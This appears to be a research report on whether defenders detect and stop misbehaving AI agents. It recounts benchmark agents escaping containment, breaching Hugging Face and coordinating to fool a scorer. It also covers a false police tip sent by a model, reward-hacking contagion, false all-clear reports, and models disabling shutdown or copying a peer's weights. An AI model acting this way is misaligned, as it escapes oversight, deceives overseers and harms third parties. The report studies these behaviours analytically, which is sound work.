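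The report may not reach a person quickly. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that operators often don't watch conversations in real time, and that some run automated processes with no human user. The Claude agent might write a clear warning in a log that an engineer doesn't read until Monday. Anthropic gives little guidance on whether Claude should repeat an unread warning, stop work or look for someone else at the company. If the engineer reads the warning and decides to do nothing, Claude can object and refuse to assist the planning agent, but it should not report the problem to anyone outside the company.

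The freight company would then have to tell somebody. The company took responsibility for appropriate use of Claude when it accepted Anthropic's usage policies, but the misbehaving agent isn't Claude, so the constitution gives the company no reason to contact Anthropic. Claude could in principle report to Anthropic, its most trusted principal. But Anthropic normally stays in the background of conversations, and an agent on a customer's server may have no way to reach it.

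The freight company would be more likely to call the software firm that sold it the planning agent. This is a sensible shortcut because the firm is the agent's operator and can order it to stop. Under OpenAI's rules, GPT should obey and not evade the shutdown. But an agent that has already copied itself without permission may not follow those rules. The firm may also prefer to fix the problem without telling OpenAI that the agent has escaped.

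If Anthropic did hear of the incident, it would have to decide whether to tell OpenAI. Neither specification covers this, because each contains one developer's instructions for its own models. Anthropic might hesitate to pass on a customer's records, or to accuse a competitor based on evidence from its own model. OpenAI might distrust the accusation because the evidence came from a competitor's model. Separately, some laws impose reporting deadlines on companies.

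OpenAI has the most power to stop the copies, because it can block the accounts without another company's permission once it has reliable evidence, but it is the last to learn about them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the freight company, Anthropic and OpenAI each had an 80% chance of doing their part promptly. The warning would then lead to a prompt shutdown 51% of the time. This would rise to 64% if the freight company wrote to OpenAI directly, and to 80% if the Claude agent had permission to send OpenAI the same report it sent its operator. A single approved address could therefore make a prompt shutdown much more likely.

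Now suppose that the planning agent uses Claude and the maintenance agent uses GPT. The warning would take much the same route, but it would be less clear at the start whether the GPT agent had to report another company's system. The GPT agent would also need to handle the evidence carefully, because delivery records contain many names and addresses, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's highest-level rules now put more emphasis on private personal information and compliance with the law.

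A defector would be harder to report if it ran on an unrelated organization's network than if the same company used both it and the agent that noticed it. If the Claude agent saw only suspicious traffic from outside, the freight company would have no contract with the other operator and might not know which model was involved. The company could block the traffic to protect itself, but it might have nobody to warn.

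The published rules therefore allow a model to oppose a defector by withholding its help and alerting its own principals, but it has to leave any attack on the defector to people. This limit is probably right while developers remain unsure of their models' judgement. However, no published rule directs an operator who receives such a warning, or the operator's model, to inform the developer that could shut the defector down. Anthropic or OpenAI could fill part of this gap alone by telling its models where to send reports about other companies' systems, but the other company would still have to agree to read those reports and act on them.

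## How defenders responded when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on a cybersecurity benchmark when they left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes this as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The two companies' response is the closest so far to a real test of whether separately controlled defenders react in time.

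### From the first alerts to OpenAI's admission

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI says a monitoring tool alerted it on 27 June that agents were scanning its research network. Staff traced the scanning to the benchmark and saw that the agents were leaving each other messages on an internal service, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't have to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded the same service, and responders then found that they had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others.

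The agents broke into Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real threats from routine security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with the first detection. The company cut the agents off on Monday 13 July. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

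Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. The Decoder reports that it had also contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that the models were its own. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its data was safe. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI.)

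The companies connected their investigations almost by accident. On 20 July, while investigating a new alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and it asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

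| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Traces an alert to the benchmark and lets the test continue |
| 5–7 July | | Finds that agents control an internal service, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Detects the intrusion and cuts the agents off | |
| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | | Receives a new alert and begins to stop the test |
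| 20 July | Confirms that OpenAI's evidence matches its own | Realises that its models were responsible |
| 21 July | | Says so publicly |
| 25 July | | Stops all training and use of the main model involved |

The alert that led to the agents' shutdown came eleven and a half days after they returned to the internet. In that time, a defector that doubled its resources every two days, as in the earlier illustration, would have increased them about 54-fold. These agents did not grow that way, and faster growth might have set off an alert sooner, but a delay this long could be serious.

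Staff took about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July to begin stopping the test. The worst break-ins to OpenAI's own systems that day began more than two and a half hours after the alert. Under a rule that OpenAI has since adopted for its new monitoring, staff should hear about worrying activity within 30 minutes and pause it if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If staff had followed this rule on 19 July, they would have stopped the agents more than an hour and a half before those break-ins began. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert, which would be a simple form of prior authorisation inside one company.

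### The blocked requests

Hugging Face first sent its records to leading commercial AI models for help working out what the agents had done. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish a victim investigating an attack from a person planning one. Hugging Face did not name the providers in its disclosure.

Hugging Face turned instead to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. It used the model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the order of the attack and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says the work took hours instead of the usual days. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the records and the stolen credentials in them also never left Hugging Face's own systems.

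This was a case of division inside a principal hierarchy, because Hugging Face was an operator of the commercial models and the developers' filters overrode its requests. But the two sides did not really disagree, and the developers would probably have helped if asked. The filters applied a general rule automatically, and Hugging Face had no exemption when it needed one. A developer can fix that far more easily than a prime minister can reconcile a divided cabinet, since it only has to decide beforehand which defenders to trust.

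On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) took responsibility for the attack and announced that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders more use of its models for security work. By then Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack with GLM-5.2.

OpenAI invited independent investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study the agents' records on its premises. Its filters at first interfered with their analysis too. OpenAI then gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters, a step that METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) calls crucial to the work. The investigators could ask for an exception in person, but a company under attack at the weekend may not know whom to call.

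It is hard to say how much the blocked requests hurt Hugging Face. The company doesn't say how much time it lost, and the filters blocked its analysis of the attack, which is separate from shutting the attacker out. A victim with fewer computers or less expertise might have lost much more. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a small company could copy this approach, and another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four small AI computers. Hugging Face advises choosing and testing such a model before an incident.

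Open-weight models help attackers as well. Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face thought the intruder might be using one.

### How the agents worked together

OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. According to METR, roughly 1,200 of them found each other through an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

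The agents were better at collective action than most accounts of self-interested actors would predict. They divided the work among teams, and some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing the test but would give the others useful information. METR did not notice agents trying to free-ride. The agents also made rules for shared work, under which one agent could own a job and others could ask it to wait or could veto a step. The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when nobody answered.

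On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action nobody wanted. Within about an hour, agents were signing messages cryptographically and checking each other's signatures. Defending systems would need a similar way to recognise forged orders to stand down.

OpenAI attributes this behaviour partly to training. It had taught its models to cooperate through an official tool, and some learned to look for partners in other ways when the tool was switched off. Training sometimes rewarded this. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply during one of the research model's training runs.

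Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom changed what they did. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, over 90% joined in. METR describes one that called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the stolen access. An objection from a single agent could restrain another, at least on a small point. When one agent asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, a second vetoed this as social engineering, and the first seems to have obeyed.

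No agent reported the attack to a person. METR's search found only three to six that considered alerting people to misbehaviour. Some of them reasoned that it wasn't their job, and others that they had no way to do it, though they did not look for one. A few raised their concerns with the other agents on the message board.

If the 1,200 agents had decided independently, the lack of any report would mean that each one's chance of reporting was very probably below 0.25%, since at that rate there would have been a 95% chance of at least one report. But nearly all of them ran the same model, with similar tasks and no obvious way to contact a person, so the lack of reports is closer to one observation than to 1,200. An agent clearly instructed to report and given an address to write to might behave quite differently.

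METR's findings also call for some caution. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that some of the attacking agents also ran on. METR found that Sol's readings of the records were often too charitable to the agents, and it could not rule out that Sol had misled it.

The agents' cooperation strengthens the view that AI systems free to act together are the greater danger. It is weaker evidence that systems from rival companies would collude. These agents had nearly identical training and a message board that preserved what earlier agents had learned, the opposite of the conditions Drexler recommends.

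### Evidence that separate control caused delay

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, and OpenAI realised on 20 July that they were its own. During that week, Hugging Face didn't know the source of the attack, and OpenAI didn't know about the attack, though the source was on its own computers. Their first conversation didn't connect the attack to its source because OpenAI was asking about its own data. It is unclear when Hugging Face found the name of OpenAI's server. If it already had the name on 17 July, a fuller exchange might have led OpenAI to stop the agents two days before they broke further into its systems.

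OpenAI and Hugging Face lacked a routine for comparing evidence, and Hugging Face had no particular reason to suspect a customer that had written to ask about its own safety. Their failure had little to do with buck-passing, since neither company held back in the hope that the other would act.

The longer delay happened inside OpenAI, where 22 days passed between the alert of 27 June and the decision to stop the test. Schweller's idea of elite consensus fits this delay reasonably well. In May, an internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, and the responders saw something similar in June. Yet OpenAI says that, in early July, the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The company now plans to specify which teams must join a response and who may order a shutdown.

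There is no sign of lasting factions at OpenAI, so its failure looks more like poor communication than poor cohesion. The prospect of slowing research may also have played a part. After the incident, OpenAI accepted tighter controls "at the cost of research velocity", and staff who considered stopping a test in June would have faced a similar slowdown with much weaker evidence of danger. The agents belonged to one company and ran on its computers, so merging every AI developer into a single organisation would not have prevented this part of the delay.

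### Evidence that one defender was enough

Hugging Face found the intruders, shut them out and reconstructed the attack without waiting for a developer's permission or a government's order, and without needing to know whose models they were. This is the sort of self-defence that Buterin hopes will become common. An open-weight model let the company avoid the restrictions that had blocked its first attempt. Hugging Face also got some help without forming a coalition, by asking Modal, a cloud computing company, to remove the agents from a customer's machine that they were using as a base.

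However, Hugging Face may have been lucky. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including those coordinating the attack. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably stopped them. So the attack was already considerably weaker when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The company would have had a harder job if all 700 had kept working until then.

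Hugging Face could also protect only its own systems. Agents kept attacking OpenAI's internal systems and had gained extensive control there by 19 July. Agents running a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI also found that its agents had used accounts on four other online services during the incident, and it then had to notify the owners.

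OpenAI could end the attack because the models ran on its own computers. Protecting Hugging Face and shutting down the agents each took only one defender, so the incident is weak evidence about threats that require several defenders at once. It supports the claim that a defector's own developer is usually best placed to stop it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, though it is easier to design an alarm for a past attack than for a future one.

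### How a power-seeking system might differ

The agents wanted to pass a test. OpenAI first thought they were after the answers, while METR concluded that they mainly hoped to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. The agents took resources that nobody had given them, which makes them defecting systems in a loose sense, but they wanted those resources for a narrow purpose. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later report on the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

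A system that sought lasting power would probably have been harder to stop. METR found that the agents often thought about getting past automated security checks but very rarely about hiding from people. A power-seeking system would have good reason to hide from people and to copy itself to computers that its developer didn't control. It might also choose victims with weaker defences than a company with many AI engineers.

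However, the intrusion is poor evidence of how often models in ordinary use would break into systems. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. In experiments after the incident, it found that the models' tendency to break into systems could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The intrusion is also a single case, and most of the evidence about the response comes from the two companies involved. METR did not check OpenAI's technical report or assess how well the company had responded.

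### A false police tip and a breach at OpenCode

On 18 July, two days before OpenAI recognised its own agents in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions ruled out purchases, logins and destructive submissions but did not forbid filling in forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

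Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) recounts that Anthropic came across the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, after 72 days, and made it public 11 days later, on 9 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

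The harm was small, but the delay was much longer than in the Hugging Face case, and separate control did not contribute to it. One developer ran the test and held all the records, and no rival or safety filter obstructed it, but it still didn't notice. The agents at Hugging Face performed more than 17,000 actions in a few days, which gave a detection system plenty to find, whereas Haiku filled in one form. A patient defector might leave traces more like the police tip, which recipients could easily mistake for spam.

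The October attack on OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, is a less certain comparison because nobody has shown that an AI system carried it out. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026) reports that attackers broke into an older system on the night before 17 October. Some affected customers had stored the digital keys they used to access AI services, and developers soon noticed unauthorised charges. Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, warned that the breach might have exposed keys to all three companies' models. OpenCode called it a "large-scale distillation attack", meaning that the thieves wanted to train another model on the outputs of leading ones, but sceptics regarded it as ordinary theft.

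The Ukrainian-language report *Хакери зламали інструмент для кодування штучного інтелекту OpenCode* (Сизов, 2026) argues from OpenCode's response that companies without approved access to less restricted models struggle to defend themselves against large attacks that use AI. Hugging Face drew the same lesson from its own response. But the report gives no example of a model refusing to help OpenCode, so it adds little to Hugging Face's first-hand account.

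The AI developers' response is better documented. Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they believed the attackers had taken, while OpenAI worked with OpenCode to restore customers' access and refund their losses. Each company could protect its own customers without waiting for the other two, because a key to one company's models doesn't work on another's.

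## Whether AI systems report, ignore or join misbehaving AI systems

None of OpenAI's agents told a person about the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody had given them an address to write to. Several experiments in 2026 gave AI agents a clearer choice about how to respond to a misbehaving teammate. In most of them the misbehaviour was reward hacking, which means passing by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Cheating on a programming test is very different from a bid for power, but researchers can plant it, repeat it and count the responses.

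### Copying a teammate's cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. About four-fifths of the agents ran one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so most were reading work by copies of themselves.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain why if they couldn't finish. An honest agent could either report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

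In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' earlier code. An automatic check usually labelled code accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it failed. The shares below are for gpt-5.6-luna and come from separate experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
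| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and an honest teammate's warning | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably apply. An accepted cheat looks like permission, and agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. Any cheat, even a rejected one, also shows other agents a method that works.

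Permission alone had a large effect. When Vaid told lone agents only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. Among the rest, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% after three rounds when they posted warnings. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

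In a smaller experiment with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 when one teammate posted a warning, and 2 when two teammates did. A warning reduced cheating much less once the system had accepted the cheat. Honest agents can therefore restrain others, but they have to object early.

Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model that Vaid tested, never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test, though not necessarily the teammate that had exploited it.

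The copying hardly counts as bandwagoning, because the agents that copied a cheat did so to pass their own test and gained nothing by making the first cheater stronger. The result is more worrying for defences that rely on many copies of one model, since a single bad example could lead copies that might have defended against misbehaviour to join in.

### Who reports a cheating teammate

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, measured agents' reports about a teammate. They formed 420 teams, each with three agents running the same model and a fourth member that followed a script. The agents worked on similar impossible tasks, with instructions not to discuss them. In a third of the teams, the scripted member said in the team chat that it had cheated and added, "Everyone does it with these broken suites." In another third, it said that it had left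 the test failing and explained why. In the rest, it said nothing.

The confession raised cheating only slightly overall, from 63% to 66%, partly because several models always or never cheated. DeepSeek V4 Pro was much easier to influence. It cheated in 78% of cases with a silent teammate, 98% after the confession and 45% after the honest message.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 told the user about the teammate's cheating in 87% to 97% of their final reports. The other five models did so in 0% to 20%. These percentages imply that the two Claude models wrote 108 of the 126 reports that disclosed the cheating, and that the other five disclosed it in 18 of 300 cases, or 6%. One of the five, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the message, so it had nothing to report. Excluding it raises the rate only to 7.5%.

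The Claude models also never cheated, while the other five cheated in most cases. A model that regards a shortcut as normal has little reason to report another agent for taking it. When the teammate confessed, 14% of cheating agents described cheating as normal or common practice, compared with 3% when the teammate was silent. Some called it "the team norm", although the only evidence was one message.

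Half of the teams knew that a human auditor would read their chat. The reporting rate was 31% among these teams and 29% among the others, which is not a reliable difference.

A mix of models would have helped here, because one report may be enough. If one agent of each of the seven models had seen the confession, and each had decided independently at the rates above, the two Claude models would both have stayed silent less than 1% of the time. A company that used only one of the other models would have heard about the cheat far less often.

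*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) found much more willingness to report. It tested 19 models on 30 tasks in which a scripted teammate falsified or hid a result and asked the model to go along with it. A model passed if it reported this to the person accountable for the result. The five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 100% of these tests. Scores for the open-weight models ranged from 98% for Kimi K3.1 Pro to 38% for gpt-oss-120b.

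The two studies' results are compatible because they tested different situations. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, a teammate asked the model for help with a fraud, which made the fraud part of the model's own work and required it to respond. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, the teammate only mentioned cheating on a different task. The flagship models that Wu and colleagues tested were also mostly newer. A defecting system would probably not ask every potential witness to join it, so the lower figures may be the better guide to what a bystander would do.

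All of these reports went to teammates, a user or the person in charge of the work. Vaid also cites a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents told their group about a cheat but lacked the tools to stop it spreading. None of these experiments tested reports to an outside authority or to the misbehaving model's developer, and the published rules for AI systems leave out such reports too.

### Missing misconduct or leaving it in place

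The models that did well with one dishonest teammate did worse when they had more work to check. Wu and colleagues asked a model to review the code and test logs of up to 16 teammates, one of which had deleted log entries that showed a forbidden edit. They counted a false all-clear when the model opened only some of the logs, missed the deletion and still made a claim about every log. In pooled results, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave no false all-clears with one or four teammates, but gave them in 21% of runs with eight and 74% with 16. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened all 16 logs every time.

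In the control runs, the flagship models reported the deletion whenever they opened the altered log. They failed when they didn't open it, and giving each reviewer less to read might largely fix that.

Opus 5.5 was also susceptible to group pressure. When one teammate asked it to approve switching off a required test, it agreed in 22% of runs. When between four and 16 teammates backed the request, it agreed in 43% to 48%. With 15 neutral teammates it agreed in 8%, so the increase came from the added support rather than the size of the team. The two OpenAI models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon never agreed. A group of misaligned systems could exploit Opus 5.5's weakness by vouching for one another.

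Models also left misconduct in place after taking over another model's work. In 165 programming tasks where an earlier, weaker model had cheated, the flagship models failed 56 times, and in 44 of those failures the final code still contained the cheat. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 inherited a cheat from Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude called the faulty test a typo, kept the cheat and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the same cheat. A model may therefore refuse to cheat but still pass on another model's cheat.

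### Protecting other models from shutdown

In the experiments so far, the worst an agent could do was ignore the misconduct or copy it. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would actively protect another model from people who wanted to shut it down. They gave eight models ordinary jobs at a fictional company, such as grading a second AI agent or clearing files off a server. If the model did the job properly, the company would shut the other agent down or delete its weights, the parameters it needs to run. The model also had a memory file that summarised 47 rounds of games with the other agent and gave that agent a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

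All eight models protected the other agent in some runs without being asked. They inflated its grades, switched off the shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server. They did this more for trusted partners, but also for agents that had been uncooperative. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a partner's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused openly and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal.

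*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, repeated the main tests on five of the models. It confirmed that the models protected other agents and mostly did more for trusted ones, but it did not confirm how often they did so. Its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points. The original team's results for that model also changed when the team tested it again.

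The replication also replaced the threatened AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job. Across four models, the human and the AI agent received about the same protection. This counts against the idea that the models were loyal to other AI systems in particular. They seem to have been reluctant to harm a colleague of either kind, which is still a problem if people rely on them to carry out a shutdown.

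The presence of another model may also make a model harder to shut down. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang put four models in situations where they had to decide on their own shutdown. GPT-4o acted to preserve itself in 1% of runs without another model present and 43% with one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 2% and 83%. Behavior varied across the four models, and some refused openly or complied fully.

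These results are only indirect evidence about collective opposition, because the threatened agents had not defected. They had lost money, scored badly or were on an old server. A model that resists deleting a weak performer might still readily help stop a system that was attacking a hospital. The models in these studies are also several releases old, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI may have trained the behaviour out of newer ones. But the studies show that a model assigned to judge another may not do so honestly. Models might also trust a defector for too long if they had worked well with it for months.

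### Paying to punish a free rider

Opposing a defector invites free-riding, which economists study with the public goods game. Each of N players receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The organiser multiplies the pool by a factor α, between 1 and N, and divides it equally among the players. A player who contributes one token therefore gets back only α/N of it. With four players and α = 1.6, each token contributed returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor, so a selfish player contributes nothing.

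Some public goods games let players pay to reduce other players' earnings. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), which adapts such games for AI agents, cites Fehr and Gächter's finding that this kind of punishment sustains cooperation among people. Punishing a free rider is itself a contribution to the common good, because the punisher pays for it and the whole group benefits if the free rider reforms.

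*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares how simulated players and people in an earlier experiment responded to punishment. When punishment was available, people contributed about 12 tokens more in the final round, but the AI agents contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less, depending on model size. Punished free riders in the human experiment retaliated against their punishers. The AI agents showed almost no sign of this, since the punishment an agent received in one round was nearly unrelated to the punishment it dealt in the next. A lack of retaliation would make opposing a misbehaving agent less risky, but the threat of punishment is of little use if it doesn't change behaviour.

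*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length became free riders in public goods games, even though they could punish and reward one another. If so, more capable models might be more inclined to leave it to others to deal with misbehaving systems.

More realistic work points the other way. METR did not notice free-riding among the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Wu and colleagues tested whether models would deal with a problem that nobody had been assigned, such as an absent colleague's urgent order. In 88 of the 91 failures in a closer study of six models, the model had never noticed the problem. When it did notice, it acted in 73 of 76 runs. These tasks seldom required much sacrifice, so they don't rule out buck-passing when acting requires more. Still, current models seem to be held back more by failing to notice problems than by unwillingness to deal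 with them.

### Same developer or different developers

Few of these experiments vary whether the two AI systems come from the same developer. Vaid's agents knew the cheater only as a teammate. Ozer and colleagues added 60 teams whose three agents came from different companies, where the confession raised cheating from 60% to 72%. But the confession came from the same scripted member, and the real agents rarely wrote to each other, so mixing agents from different companies changed little about what each one saw.

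Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained two small open-weight models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, to cheat on programming tests. They then gave 14 other models examples of each one's code as reference material. The table shows how often some of these 14 models cheated in the same way after seeing ten examples.

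| Model that saw the examples | Cheats by the Qwen model | Cheats by the Gemma model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 77% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0% |

Models clearly copied cheating from other developers' models, and having the same developer did not visibly increase the copying. After seeing the Qwen model's cheats, the five Qwen models in the study copied them 12% of the time on average, compared with 29% for the nine models from other companies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro copied the Qwen model far more than it copied Google's Gemma.

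The comparison has two flaws. Some of the Qwen models may have been too weak to copy the trick, and the two cheating models used different tricks. The Qwen model mostly added a file that looked like an ordinary part of the test setup, while the Gemma model mostly ended the test early with a command that had no obvious purpose. The type of cheat probably mattered more than which model used it.

Vaid found that agents copied cheats written by another agent in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. Agents may copy code more readily when it resembles their own, though the two sets of cheats could have differed in other ways.

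The follow-up study *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* varies the name of the agent facing shutdown. When a Gemini model is tested, for example, the other agent is called Gemini, Claude, Llama or the invented name Alpha. This measures the effect of the name. Both agents still work for the same fictional company, so the study doesn't test whether a model would act against a system that someone else controls.

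A better experiment would vary the model and the people in control separately. An agent would see a second agent copy itself to an unauthorised server. The second agent would run on the same model or a rival developer's, and would work for the same company or a different one. The first agent could ignore the second, help it, refuse its requests, tell its own operator or write to the developer able to shut the second agent down. Acting should take time away from the first agent's own task. Only half of the first agents should be told to watch for misbehaviour, so that the experiment can distinguish agents that are unwilling to act from those that had no reason to look.

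*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) uses groups of three agents of one type and one of another. Researchers could use the same design with three models from one developer and one from another.

Such an experiment would need only about 84 agents per condition, Vaid's usual number, to have the customary 80% chance of detecting a rise in reporting from 50% to 70%. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take nearly 400 per condition. Researchers would also need several models from each developer, because the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 in the table above is larger than many of the gaps between companies.

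## Whether developers can arrange a joint response in advance

Developers' rules leave any attack on a defecting system to people, so the speed of a joint response depends on how quickly staff at different companies can reach each other and on what the companies have already agreed to do. As of the end of 2026, the leading developers have agreed to exchange some safety information but have not announced any agreement to act together against a defecting system.

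### The Frontier Model Forum

The main standing link is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes what the agreement covers:

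- vulnerabilities, such as ways to get around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to break into a model or manipulate it
- worrying capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, skill at hacking, and autonomy

A company may use the information it receives only for listed safety purposes, such as improving its monitoring or preparing response plans. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. So companies are cooperating, though outsiders can't tell how quickly they pass on warnings.

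A member that caught a rival's model copying itself could probably share the evidence under this agreement, since it covers both model autonomy and signs of an intrusion, but the member could also choose not to. The Frontier Model Forum treats sharing as an ongoing exchange in anticipation of future risks. It treats the response to an actual incident as a separate job, led by the affected developer's own technical, legal and security staff. It says outside lawyers, consultants and government agencies might help, but mentions no duty on other members to do so.

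Hugging Face was not a member, so it could not use the forum to reach OpenAI in July. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members either. The forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other companies that build the most advanced models.

The forum also warns that companies will share less if a message to a rival can trigger a legal duty to report to a regulator, so it wants to keep sharing between companies separate from reporting to regulators. That makes sense, but it could leave six companies aware of a warning sign that no regulator knows about.

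### The talks on a standards body

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, confirmed on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for several weeks. Nine days later, The Information reported that they planned to found a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

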